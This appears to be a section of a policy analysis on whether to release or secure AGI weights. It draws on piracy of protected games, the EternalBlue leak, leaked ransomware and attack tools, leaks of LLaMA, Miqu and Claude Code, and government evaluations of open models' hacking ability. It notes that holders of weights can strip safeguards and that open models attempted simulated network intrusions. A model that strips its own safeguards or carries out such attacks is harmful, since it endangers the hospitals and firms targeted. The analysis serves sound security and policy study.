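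The length of the delay matters because a thief can do no harm with an AGI until the theft, while the harm from public release can begin at once. Suppose that a competitor will publish an equally capable model after a year, so that only the first year counts, and that a thief does harm at a steady rate from the month of the theft. With the same invented numbers as before, immediate release leads to 70 units of harm, and secrecy leads to 100 if the theft happens on the first day. But with one developer and a 5 per cent monthly risk of theft, the thief has the AGI for an average of only 3.3 of the 12 months, and secrecy leads to about 27 units of harm.

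With five such developers, the first thief has an AGI for 8.7 months on average. The harm under secrecy is then about 73, slightly more than under release. If defenders used the months before the theft to repair enough flaws to cut this harm by 5 per cent, it would fall to about 69, and secrecy would be better. If the thief instead did all the harm in the month of the theft, the total under secrecy would be about 95, and defenders would have to prevent more than a quarter of it to bring it below 70.

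## Who used leaked and pirated software

Epiphany predicted in 2012 that thieves would have an AGI's code within a day, citing as evidence that pirates crack commercial software within days. Ordinary software has been stolen for much longer than AI has, and that record shows how long protection lasts and who uses the copies.

### How quickly pirates crack games

Computer games provide the best test of the claim about piracy. Since 2014, many publishers have protected their games with Denuvo, a program that tries to stop people running altered or copied versions. Pirates can defeat it in two ways. A crack changes the game itself to remove or disable the protection. A bypass leaves the game mostly unchanged and gives Denuvo false information so that it accepts the pirate's copy as legitimate.

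Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version of Denuvo's copy protection. An upgrade then kept them out for about a year and a half, but by 2017 they were again releasing cracked games on the day the games went on sale. From around 2018, a single game could take them weeks or months. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people were trying to crack Denuvo, and the vast majority of protected games remained uncracked.

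In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a working bypass of Denuvo's protection for one game and explained how it worked. The bypass used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath Windows and can intercept other programs' requests to the processor. Other pirates adapted the method, and in early 2026 they released a pirated copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its official launch, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. Maruccia later reported in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that pirates had a crack or a bypass for every known Denuvo game except a few virtual-reality titles.

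The claim "within days" was true of 2017 and early 2026 but false for most of the years between. It was probably fair when Epiphany wrote it, two years before Denuvo existed, because someone with moderate skill could get past the older disc checks in an afternoon.

Cracking games was slow for years, then sped up because one group published a method that worked on many of them. AI developers who rely on similar defences could likewise be breached together, after years without any apparent break-ins.

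Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, has had some success in fighting back. On 14 September 2026, Denuvo sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games. The lawsuit seems to have frightened people it did not name more than it frightened voices38. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that voices38 had released more cracks since Denuvo compiled its list, and responded to the lawsuit by posting that everything would continue as normal. But less than two weeks later, the group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down, with a member citing the risk of legal action (TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026)).

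A new version of Denuvo resisted the usual bypass in October. According to GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11*, pirates had an improved bypass by the end of the month and a full crack in November. If that report is right, the new version delayed pirates by a few weeks.

### What a few weeks are worth

Delaying a crack by a few weeks can be worth a lot of money. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, found that a game's weekly revenue was about 19 per cent lower once a crack was available. He studied 86 Denuvo games that went on sale on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that most publishers don't disclose sales, so he estimated them from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player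 games, the number of active players.

Games lost more revenue the earlier pirates cracked them. A game cracked in its first week earned about 20 per cent less overall than it would have with its protection intact. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives the loss as 5 per cent for a crack after six weeks and nearly zero after 12. In Volckmann's sample, the protection usually lasted at least 12 weeks.

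The comparison would be misleading if pirates cracked the most popular games first, because popular games may lose sales at a different rate. Volckmann checked for this and found nothing that predicted a quick crack. Heise's *Games* notes that more expensive and better-reviewed games were not cracked sooner. Among games that interested pirates at all, the timing of cracks looked random (TechSpot), which makes it more likely that the cracks caused the losses. The sales figures are still estimates, though, and sales may not fall in proportion to reviews.

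Publishers therefore have good reason to pay for protection that they expect to fail. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo for more than three months. This suggests that a secret can be worth keeping even if somebody will eventually get it. A developer that keeps an AGI from thieves for three months might get most of the benefit of secrecy too, if defenders can make the most urgent repairs in that time.

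But the 12-week figure doesn't apply to AGI. A crack stops mattering to a publisher once most of the likely buyers have bought the game, whereas a stolen AGI remains dangerous until defences can withstand it, which could take years.

A pirated copy of a game is sometimes better than a paid one. The anti-piracy software Denuvo limits how many times a customer can activate a game, and some players say it makes games run worse, which Denuvo denies. Pirates with a fully cracked copy avoid the restrictions that paying customers have to accept. Overly strict safeguards on an AI model can burden honest users in the same way.

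The hypervisor bypass has the opposite drawback. To use it, pirates must turn off important Windows security features and install a program, written by strangers, that controls the whole computer. A serious flaw in that program could give an intruder the same control. Some pirates accept this risk for a free game, but a hospital could not sensibly accept it on computers that hold patients' records. So even a stolen program that anyone can download may be hardest for the most careful organisations to use.

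### EternalBlue

Pirated games mostly cost their publishers money. When attack tools leak, the victims are usually people who had nothing to do with making them.

The best-known example began at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and computers. The NSA had found flaws in the way Windows computers share files over a network. It wrote exploits for them, including one called EternalBlue, and kept them secret so that it could go on using them. Security researchers call the hackers behind these tools the Equation Group. Events then unfolded over about 15 months:

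- **31 March 2016.** A spying group that the security company Symantec calls Buckeye attacks a target in Hong Kong with a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group tool that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. An hour later it attacks an educational institution in Belgium.
- **August 2016.** Unknown people calling themselves the Shadow Brokers start to publish Equation Group tools and offer the full collection to the highest bidder.
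- **14 March 2017.** Microsoft issues a patch for the file-sharing flaws.
- **14 April 2017.** The Shadow Brokers publish a large final batch, including EternalBlue and DoublePulsar.
- **12 May 2017.** WannaCry, a program that encrypts people's files and demands money to unlock them, uses EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer around the world. It disrupts hospitals across England.
- **27 June 2017.** NotPetya, which looks like WannaCry but mainly destroys data, spreads from Ukraine to companies in many countries. It uses EternalBlue too.

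Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says that WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage.

Nobody outside Buckeye knew about its early attacks until Symantec's *Buckeye* described them in 2019. Symantec thought Buckeye might have built its own version of the Equation Group's tools from network traffic captured during an Equation Group attack, rather than stealing them. The evidence gave less support to the other explanations, that Buckeye had found the tools on a poorly secured server or that an insider had supplied them. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's program for managing the tools, which suggests that it obtained only a few of them.

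Buckeye's exploit combined one of the flaws that Microsoft patched in March 2017 with the group's own addition, a second Windows flaw that Symantec reported to Microsoft only in September 2018. Lechtik and Grossman (2019) also concluded in *UPSynergy* that the group had apparently developed its own capabilities. A skilled rival may therefore be able to copy a secret attack by seeing it used. Someone who used an AGI for hacking would run a similar risk with each exploit the AGI wrote, although the victims would not learn the AGI's weights.

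The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. That warning would explain how Microsoft had a patch ready a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

Before the leak, Symantec saw Buckeye use the tools against a few organisations, probably to steal information. After the leak, many attackers rushed to use them. This fits the earlier distinction between a private theft and a public leak. But the difference in harm may be smaller than it looks, because spying often goes unnoticed, unlike an attack that stops a company's computers from working.

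The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. North Korea and Russia both had skilled hackers before the leak, yet both evidently found the NSA's exploit useful. The attackers who did the most damage with a public leak in 2017 were probably governments that had not managed to get the exploit earlier. This weakens the argument that the most capable attackers would already have an AGI, so publishing it would mostly equip amateurs.

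Microsoft released its patch 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya did. Many organisations had not installed it, and some still used versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely patched. NotPetya could also take passwords from one infected computer and use them to enter others on the same network, including patched ones. A company might have patched 999 of its 1,000 computers and still lost most of them. So even a free, working patch may protect people much less than its maker intends.

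EternalBlue gives only weak support to premise 3, that people are safer if they hold a copy. A company could use the exploit to check whether its own computers were vulnerable, and the leak may also have helped Symantec recognise DoublePulsar in Buckeye's earlier attacks. But the patch protected people from EternalBlue, and Microsoft could write it without anyone publishing the exploit. The NSA could have protected Windows users years earlier by telling Microsoft. That would have been much closer to giving defenders the capability first than to releasing it publicly.

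Buckeye seemed to stop work in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But somebody kept using its exploit until at least September 2018, and Symantec found a version apparently built on 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw. Buckeye's copy may therefore have passed to other people, and a stolen AGI could change hands in the same way.

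### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

EternalBlue might be unusual, since few exploits come from an agency as skilled as the NSA. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of Symantec measured a larger group of attacks in 2012. They studied zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before the public knows about it.

Zero-day attacks are hard to count because nobody is looking for them when they happen, so Bilge and Dumitras searched for them in older records (*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, 2013). They took files that Symantec's antivirus program had learned to recognise as attacks on known flaws and checked when those files had first appeared on people's computers. If a file had appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw, it was evidence of a zero-day attack. The records came from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data, according to eWeek.

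Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, and nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by up to 100,000 times (The Register, 2012).

Both sides of the argument about release can use these figures. Attackers had about ten months, on average, to exploit a flaw before its victims knew about it, so secrecy did not keep people safe. But those attacks were few compared with the number that followed once the flaws were published. Many attackers evidently learned of the flaws only when someone else revealed them. They resemble the attackers in *k*, who would gain the means to attack only from a release.

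The study covered only eighteen flaws, and 100,000 is the largest increase that Bilge and Dumitras saw, not the typical one. Their method could not detect flaws that were still secret, so it may have missed the longest-running attacks.

They also counted attacks whether or not they succeeded. Suppose attackers use a secret flaw ten times a month and always succeed because there is no patch. After someone discloses the flaw, the number of attacks rises a thousandfold, to 10,000 a month. If 95 per cent of the targets have installed a patch, 500 attacks succeed, 50 times as many as before. The number of successful attacks falls back to ten only when 99.9 per cent of targets have the patch. In this example disclosure does harm at first but is better in the long run if enough people eventually install the patch, because the secret attacks could otherwise continue for years. Each secret attack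 may also do more harm, because a spy with a rare exploit is likely to save it for valuable targets.

### Tools that a patch cannot disable

All of these cases involve repairable flaws. EternalBlue stopped working on a computer as soon as its owner installed Microsoft's patch. An AGI that had used EternalBlue could then look for another flaw. Defenders could use an AGI to look for it too, but no single repair would make the attacker's AGI useless. The closest precedents are therefore leaked tools that do not depend on one flaw.

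Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already got into a company's network and is moving from one computer to the next. Its owner, Fortra, checks its customers and charges them thousands of dollars a year. Criminals used cracked copies for free, including gangs that attacked hospitals with ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. The sales restrictions therefore mainly constrained people who obeyed them, as advocates of open release would expect. But the cracked copies did add to what these criminals could do, because they had not had to write such a tool themselves.

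Fortra and others have since made the copies harder to use. In November 2022 Google published rules for detecting many old versions of Cobalt Strike. The cracked copies were usually out of date, so companies could block them without affecting testers who had paid for the latest version. In 2023 a New York court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control their copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency told hosting companies about 690 internet addresses connected with unlicensed copies. The companies had shut down 593 of them by the end of the week.

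In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and some criminals probably switched to other tools. Even so, the fall is some evidence that courts and police can reduce the use of copies they cannot delete.

The same approach would be harder with an AGI. A criminal who uses Cobalt Strike has to control it from a server on the internet, and investigators can recognise such servers from outside. Someone with a stolen AGI could run it on private computers and send out only the finished attack, which need not reveal what wrote it. Investigators might do better to watch for the large groups of chips needed to run the AGI, at least until ordinary computers could run it.

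Criminals' own programs leak too. In September 2021 someone posted the source code of Babuk, a kind of ransomware, on a Russian-language forum. By May 2023 the security company SentinelOne had found ten families of ransomware that used Babuk's code to attack VMware ESXi, a system that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Such systems attract attackers because encrypting one machine can stop dozens of services. Before the leak, a gang that couldn't write such a program would have had to buy one or join a gang that had one.

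The leak also helped defenders. It included keys for unlocking the data of some people Babuk had already attacked, and the antivirus company Avast used them to make a free recovery tool. Researchers could also study the source code and learn to recognise programs derived from it. But the code remained useful to attackers for years, and Avast's tool could not help the victims of new gangs, which could generate new keys.

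Ten families in about 20 months is a small number for a program that anyone could download. Most people don't want to commit extortion, and those who do need more than the code. They have to break into a company, avoid its security staff, find the important machines, negotiate a payment and launder the money. Babuk's code did only one part of an attack. An AGI could do most of the rest, or teach a beginner to do it, so leaking one might produce far more active attackers than leaking Babuk did.

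## Where leaked and open AI models have gone, and who can run them

Anyone who downloaded Babuk's code could run it on an ordinary computer. The weights of an AI model can spread just as fast, but most people who download a large model don't have a machine that can run it. Counting copies is therefore a poor way to judge how many people have gained the model's abilities.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, and it allowed no commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and CyberScoop reports that the model quickly spread across the internet. The link led to a torrent, which lets people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so Meta could not stop the spread by shutting down one website. Vice's *Facebook's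 Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that LLaMA was the first private model from a major technology company to leak to the public.

Some copies came from sources other than 4chan. A developer known as shawwn (2023) told The Verge on 6 March that the files had come from Facebook.

People were using the model within a day. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes a user who ran the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, on 4 March in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, at a time when the best gaming cards had 24. On 10 March a programmer published llama.cpp, free software that could run the small version on a laptop, and on 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version they had trained to follow instructions. A well-known altered version therefore appeared ten days after the leak, although the Stanford team was the kind of group that Meta had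 meant to supply anyway.

Meta sent copyright notices to get links to the files removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. A spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers so they could evaluate them. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. None of this recovered any leaked copies. In July Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, and let most companies use it commercially.

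### Miqu

In late January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reports that it matched or beat the best open-weight model from the French developer Mistral in most of the first tests, and that in one test only GPT-4 did better. Some people guessed that Mistral had leaked it for publicity.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a more ordinary explanation, quoted by VentureBeat. Mistral had retrained Llama 2 for a few early customers, and an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of them had leaked an old copy. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help an owner trace a file to the customer who received it. A watermark may make customers more careful, but it doesn't let the owner take back a leaked file.

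Miqu leaked from a small group that its developer had given the weights to, and LLaMA probably did too. This is a reason to be wary of sharing weights with chosen partners. It is a weaker argument against programmes like Project Glasswing, whose members never receive the weights and so can't leak them.

### Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging a release. The company had accidentally revealed the existence of Mythos days earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

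Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public software library. It left a 59.8-megabyte debugging file in version 2.1.88, which readers could use to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code (TechSpot, 2026). Within hours, people had put copies on GitHub. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that other users bookmarked or duplicated the copies tens of thousands of times.

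The leaked code controls how Claude Code plans a task, calls other programs and runs commands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data or passwords had leaked. The file was also too small to hold a large model's weights. The weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, take up about 26,000 times as much space.

Someone with the leaked code still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude, or connect the program to a different model, because the code did not let them run Claude themselves. But rivals could learn from it how Anthropic gets good work out of a model, and attackers could look for flaws in a tool that many programmers have on their computers.

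### Who can lawfully use a leak

Stanford's researchers described Alpaca publicly but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, notes the irony that careful researchers would obey Meta's rules while bad actors would use the leaked model.

The same thing would happen with a leaked AGI. Lawyers for a hospital or an antivirus company would probably forbid its security staff to use the files. Even doubt about the law is enough to deter such organisations. In 2023 it was unclear whether copyright covered model weights at all, but few companies would want to be the test case. A criminal gang that already risks prison for extortion has little reason to worry about copyright.

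A leak may therefore be worse than a deliberate release, even though the same files reach the same attackers. Let *f* be the share of defenders willing to use a leaked copy. With the invented numbers from earlier sections (*H* = 100, *h* = 40 and *k* = 30), a release causes 70 units of harm. If only half the defenders use the leaked files (*f* = 0.5), a leak causes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 + 30 = 100 units. In general, a leak causes (1 − *f*)(*H* − *h*) more units of harm than a release.

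Publishing the weights under a free licence removes the legal risk for everyone, which is a point in favour of release. A developer that kept the weights private could still license them on the day they leaked, but LLaMA's history suggests that it might not. After LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown notices, and most businesses had to wait over four months for a successor they could use. A developer could promise in advance to license anything that leaks, but this might encourage an employee who favoured release to leak the files.

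The risk of legal action from Anthropic evidently didn't deter the thousands of people who copied Claude Code's source. An individual volunteer may take a legal risk that a hospital won't, so *f* is probably higher for hobbyists than for the organisations with the most to protect.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in fast memory. The amount is roughly

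memory = number of weights × bytes per weight.

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes. The files took up 1.56 terabytes when Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded them, because some of the weights use more than 4 bits. Running the model also requires memory for the text it is processing.

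Featherless, another hosting company, explains that Kimi K3 has 896 components called experts, of which 16 are active for each token, so it calculates with about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. This makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but doesn't greatly reduce the memory it needs, since the next token may need different experts.

One server with eight of the largest current AI chips is enough to run Kimi K3. AMD lists 288 gigabytes of memory on each of its MI355X chips, or about 2.3 terabytes for eight. Older chips have less memory, so a user needs more of them. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes a setup with 32 of its H200 chips. Northflank says that Moonshot, the developer, recommends 64 or more chips for a commercial service, which must answer many customers at once.

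Meta designed Muse Glimmer for much smaller machines. It has 30 billion weights, which would fill about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers reduced this to below 20 gigabytes, so the model fits on one consumer graphics card. Retraining the model takes more memory than running it. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a practical minimum of one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes for light retraining, and eight such chips for retraining all the weights.

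### What renting changes

People can run Kimi K3 on rented servers instead of buying their own. On 28 July 2026 Hyperstack ran it on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips, an older type that the official instructions don't list. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. The chips cost $64 an hour, which comes to about $10,750 a week or $561,000 a year.

A large hospital or a successful ransomware gang could afford to rent the server for a week. A volunteer probably couldn't, but might not need a whole server. Thunder Compute reports that hosting services charge $3 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3 and $15 per million tokens it produces. The price of an hour's server rental would buy more than four million tokens of answers, which is plenty for someone with occasional questions.

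A service that sells a model's answers can check requests for misuse and close accounts. A company that rents out chips knows who is paying, but it doesn't normally read what its customers run on them. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would prefer to rent chips or use a smaller model at home.

Someone without a data centre could therefore use a stolen or published AGI by renting a server. Many criminals could afford to run an AGI of Kimi K3's size for a few days at a time. Competing with its developer would cost far more, which fits Alexander's revised view that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. Running thousands of copies at once would also take many more chips than one server holds.

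### From the data centre to the gaming card

The amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given ability falls quickly. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch compared the models using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, along with users' ratings of their answers. It warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so these models may lag somewhat further behind on real work. As of late November 2026, Epoch had not listed a newer estimate for consumer hardware.

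Gaming cards gain the abilities of large models when developers train new, smaller models that do nearly as well. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling it from its larger Muse model. The large models don't shrink enough to fit on these cards. Even at a single bit per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 350 gigabytes, many times what a gaming card can hold.

If an AGI's weights stayed secret, outsiders could train a smaller model only on the answers they managed to collect from it. After a release or leak, anyone who could rent enough chips could run the AGI for as long as they liked, train a small model on its outputs, and post the result. The owner could not limit the number of questions or see who was asking them. So even if the first AGI needed a large server, publishing it might shorten the time before people could run something similar at home.

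### The lag behind closed models

Most deliberately published models have been weaker at release than the best closed models of the time. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Its previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months.

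Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model published on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025. Epoch thinks the true gap between open and closed models is probably larger, because it can score only models with enough public results and leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones.

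The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag for one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April on nine sets of tasks in computer security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American systems. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had appeared only about two months behind.

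CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek's model had a 50 per cent chance of solving. CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private, so developers had less opportunity to tune their models for them. The eight-month estimate is therefore more believable than the two-month one for this model, but it isn't an average for open-weight models in general.

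For misuse, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the lag in mathematics. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in July 2026 for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* relies mainly on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

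AISI also asked the models to attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. From these results AISI put open models' overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This range seems to understate the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not among the best at hacking when it came out.

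Later results don't clearly show the gap closing further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests run just before Moonshot published the model's weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models wrote exploits that took full control of the program for about 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate that the top open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch uses different tests from AISI, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown since July.

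Averages can also hide what an attacker may achieve by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Repeated attempts can also be cheap, as AISI estimated that one long attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. But the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network the nine failed attempts might have set off alarms.

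A lag of 4 to 7 months would give defenders with access to a closed AGI a useful head start if they could finish their most urgent repairs before a rival published something similar.

### Can safeguards last?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and some open-weight models have few to begin with. AISI says that safeguards barely affected its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

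Researchers have had more success by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. The filtered models lost none of the unrelated abilities the researchers tested.

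But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question. Having to find that information first is a real obstacle for someone using a small model, but an AGI with access to a search engine could find it itself. Developers also have to decide what to leave out before training begins, and the method is harder to apply to computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. AISI thinks combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, though none of them guarantees safety.

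## Whether the same tool helps attackers or defenders more

Once someone has stripped the safeguards from a published model, a hospital and a criminal gang can both use everything it can do. According to premise 3, the hospital is still safer than it would be without a copy. In the algebra, this means *h*, the harm a thief does to people who have copies, is smaller than *H*, the harm to people who don't. Researchers have studied versions of this question since the early 2000s, mostly for software flaws. The answer depends largely on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find.

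### Code as a target and code as a tool

A published program may be a target, such as an open-source web server that a bank uses and criminals search for flaws. It may also be a tool that people use to attack other systems, like Cobalt Strike. Advocates of release mostly cite open-source successes that involve targets. Many people read the web server's code, some of them find flaws, and the maintainers fix them for everyone. Attackers learn little from this process about breaking into anything else.

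An AGI would be both a system that people can attack and a tool for attacking or defending other systems. Outsiders who examined a published AGI might find ways to trick it, and the developer could correct these in the next version. But people who fear misuse are worried about attacks on other systems, such as a hospital's records, and scrutiny of the AGI's code won't fix the flaws in those. The hospital would have to use the AGI to find and fix them, and a criminal gang could use the same AGI to exploit them.

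A rule in cryptography has a similar limit. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that an enemy knows how a cipher works, so only the key has to stay secret. A bank can publish its encryption method because it keeps the key secret. This reasoning doesn't extend to publishing an AGI's weights, because the developer then holds back nothing that works like a key.

### Anderson's equivalence

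The computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under simple assumptions, opening a program's code helps attackers and defenders equally. He started from how testing improves a program. Testers find the obvious faults first, such as one that appears every ten minutes, and then the rarer ones. After a million hours they should have found most faults that appear more than once in a million hours. The rate at which further tests reveal a fault is therefore about

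*K*/*t*,

where *t* is the testing time so far and *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

Suppose the owner closes the code, and this makes faults λ times harder to find for both testers and attackers. Then *t* hours of testing remove only as many faults as *t*/λ hours would have removed before. Anyone who could still read the code would find the remaining faults at a rate of λ*K*/*t*. But attackers can't read it, so they find faults at 1/λ of that rate, which is *K*/*t*, the same as when the code was open.

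For example, let *K* = 1, *t* = 10,000 hours and λ = 10. If the code is open, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a fault that the testers missed. If it is closed, the testers have done the equivalent of only 1,000 hours, so an attacker with the code would need about 1,000 hours. An attacker without the code works ten times more slowly and so needs about 10,000 hours, the same as with open code.

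The same reasoning applies to a tool that makes faults easier to find. If everyone has an AGI that finds them ten times faster, attackers are no better off in the long run, because defenders will have removed more faults. But defenders tested today's software without an AGI, so on the day of release attackers could find its faults at ten times the previous rate, or 10*K*/*t*.

Defenders can bring the rate back to *K*/*t* by testing for another 0.9*t* hours with the AGI. In the example, that is 9,000 hours, which a thousand copies of the AGI could finish in nine hours. A small charity with one rented server would need about a year. If defenders finish this testing and install the repairs before attackers get the AGI, attackers never benefit from the tenfold rate.

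### What breaks the equality

Anderson claimed only that open and closed systems would be equally secure under ideal conditions. In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount under ideal conditions. In practice, when governments auctioned radio frequencies for mobile phones, Britain raised a huge sum and the Netherlands very little. The theorem was still useful because economists could ask which of its conditions had failed.

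Anderson's result requires many independent faults, which people find at random and fix immediately. He described several ways in which real systems differ:

- Repairs take time. One study found that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. Customers may also have good reason to delay a patch, since it might stop an important system from working.
- A program may have a vast number of rare faults. If it has a million, each of which takes a billion hours to find, an attacker will come across one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has only a 0.1 per cent chance of having found that particular fault.
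- Faults may be related. Programmers developed general defences against stack overflows, a common kind of memory error. But after researchers published the first attacks on the obscure processors that protect cash-machine PINs, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
- Some testers try harder than others. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.
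- Owners may not want to repair their products. One company that received advance warning of a flaw from Anderson's team spent the entire period arguing about which department was to blame.
- Defenders may rely on one another. If security depends on everybody's combined effort, each of them has a reason to do too little and let the others work.

An AGI might remove some of these differences. It would not get bored with the dull parts of a program, where Anderson says security failures often occur, and it could write patches as well as find faults. But a reluctant company could still refuse a patch, and a hospital still couldn't switch off its scanners to install one. These delays would continue to favour attackers after a public release.

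### When both sides search harder

Even if repairs were immediate, giving everyone a better way to find flaws might help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model. A program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each choosing at random. Defenders repair everything they find. The average number of flaws left for attackers to use is

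*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If attackers and defenders each find one, the attackers have probably found one that the defenders missed, so attackers can use 0.9 flaws on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and reaches zero if both find all ten. A better search tool therefore helps attackers while both sides find few of the flaws, and helps defenders once both find most of them.

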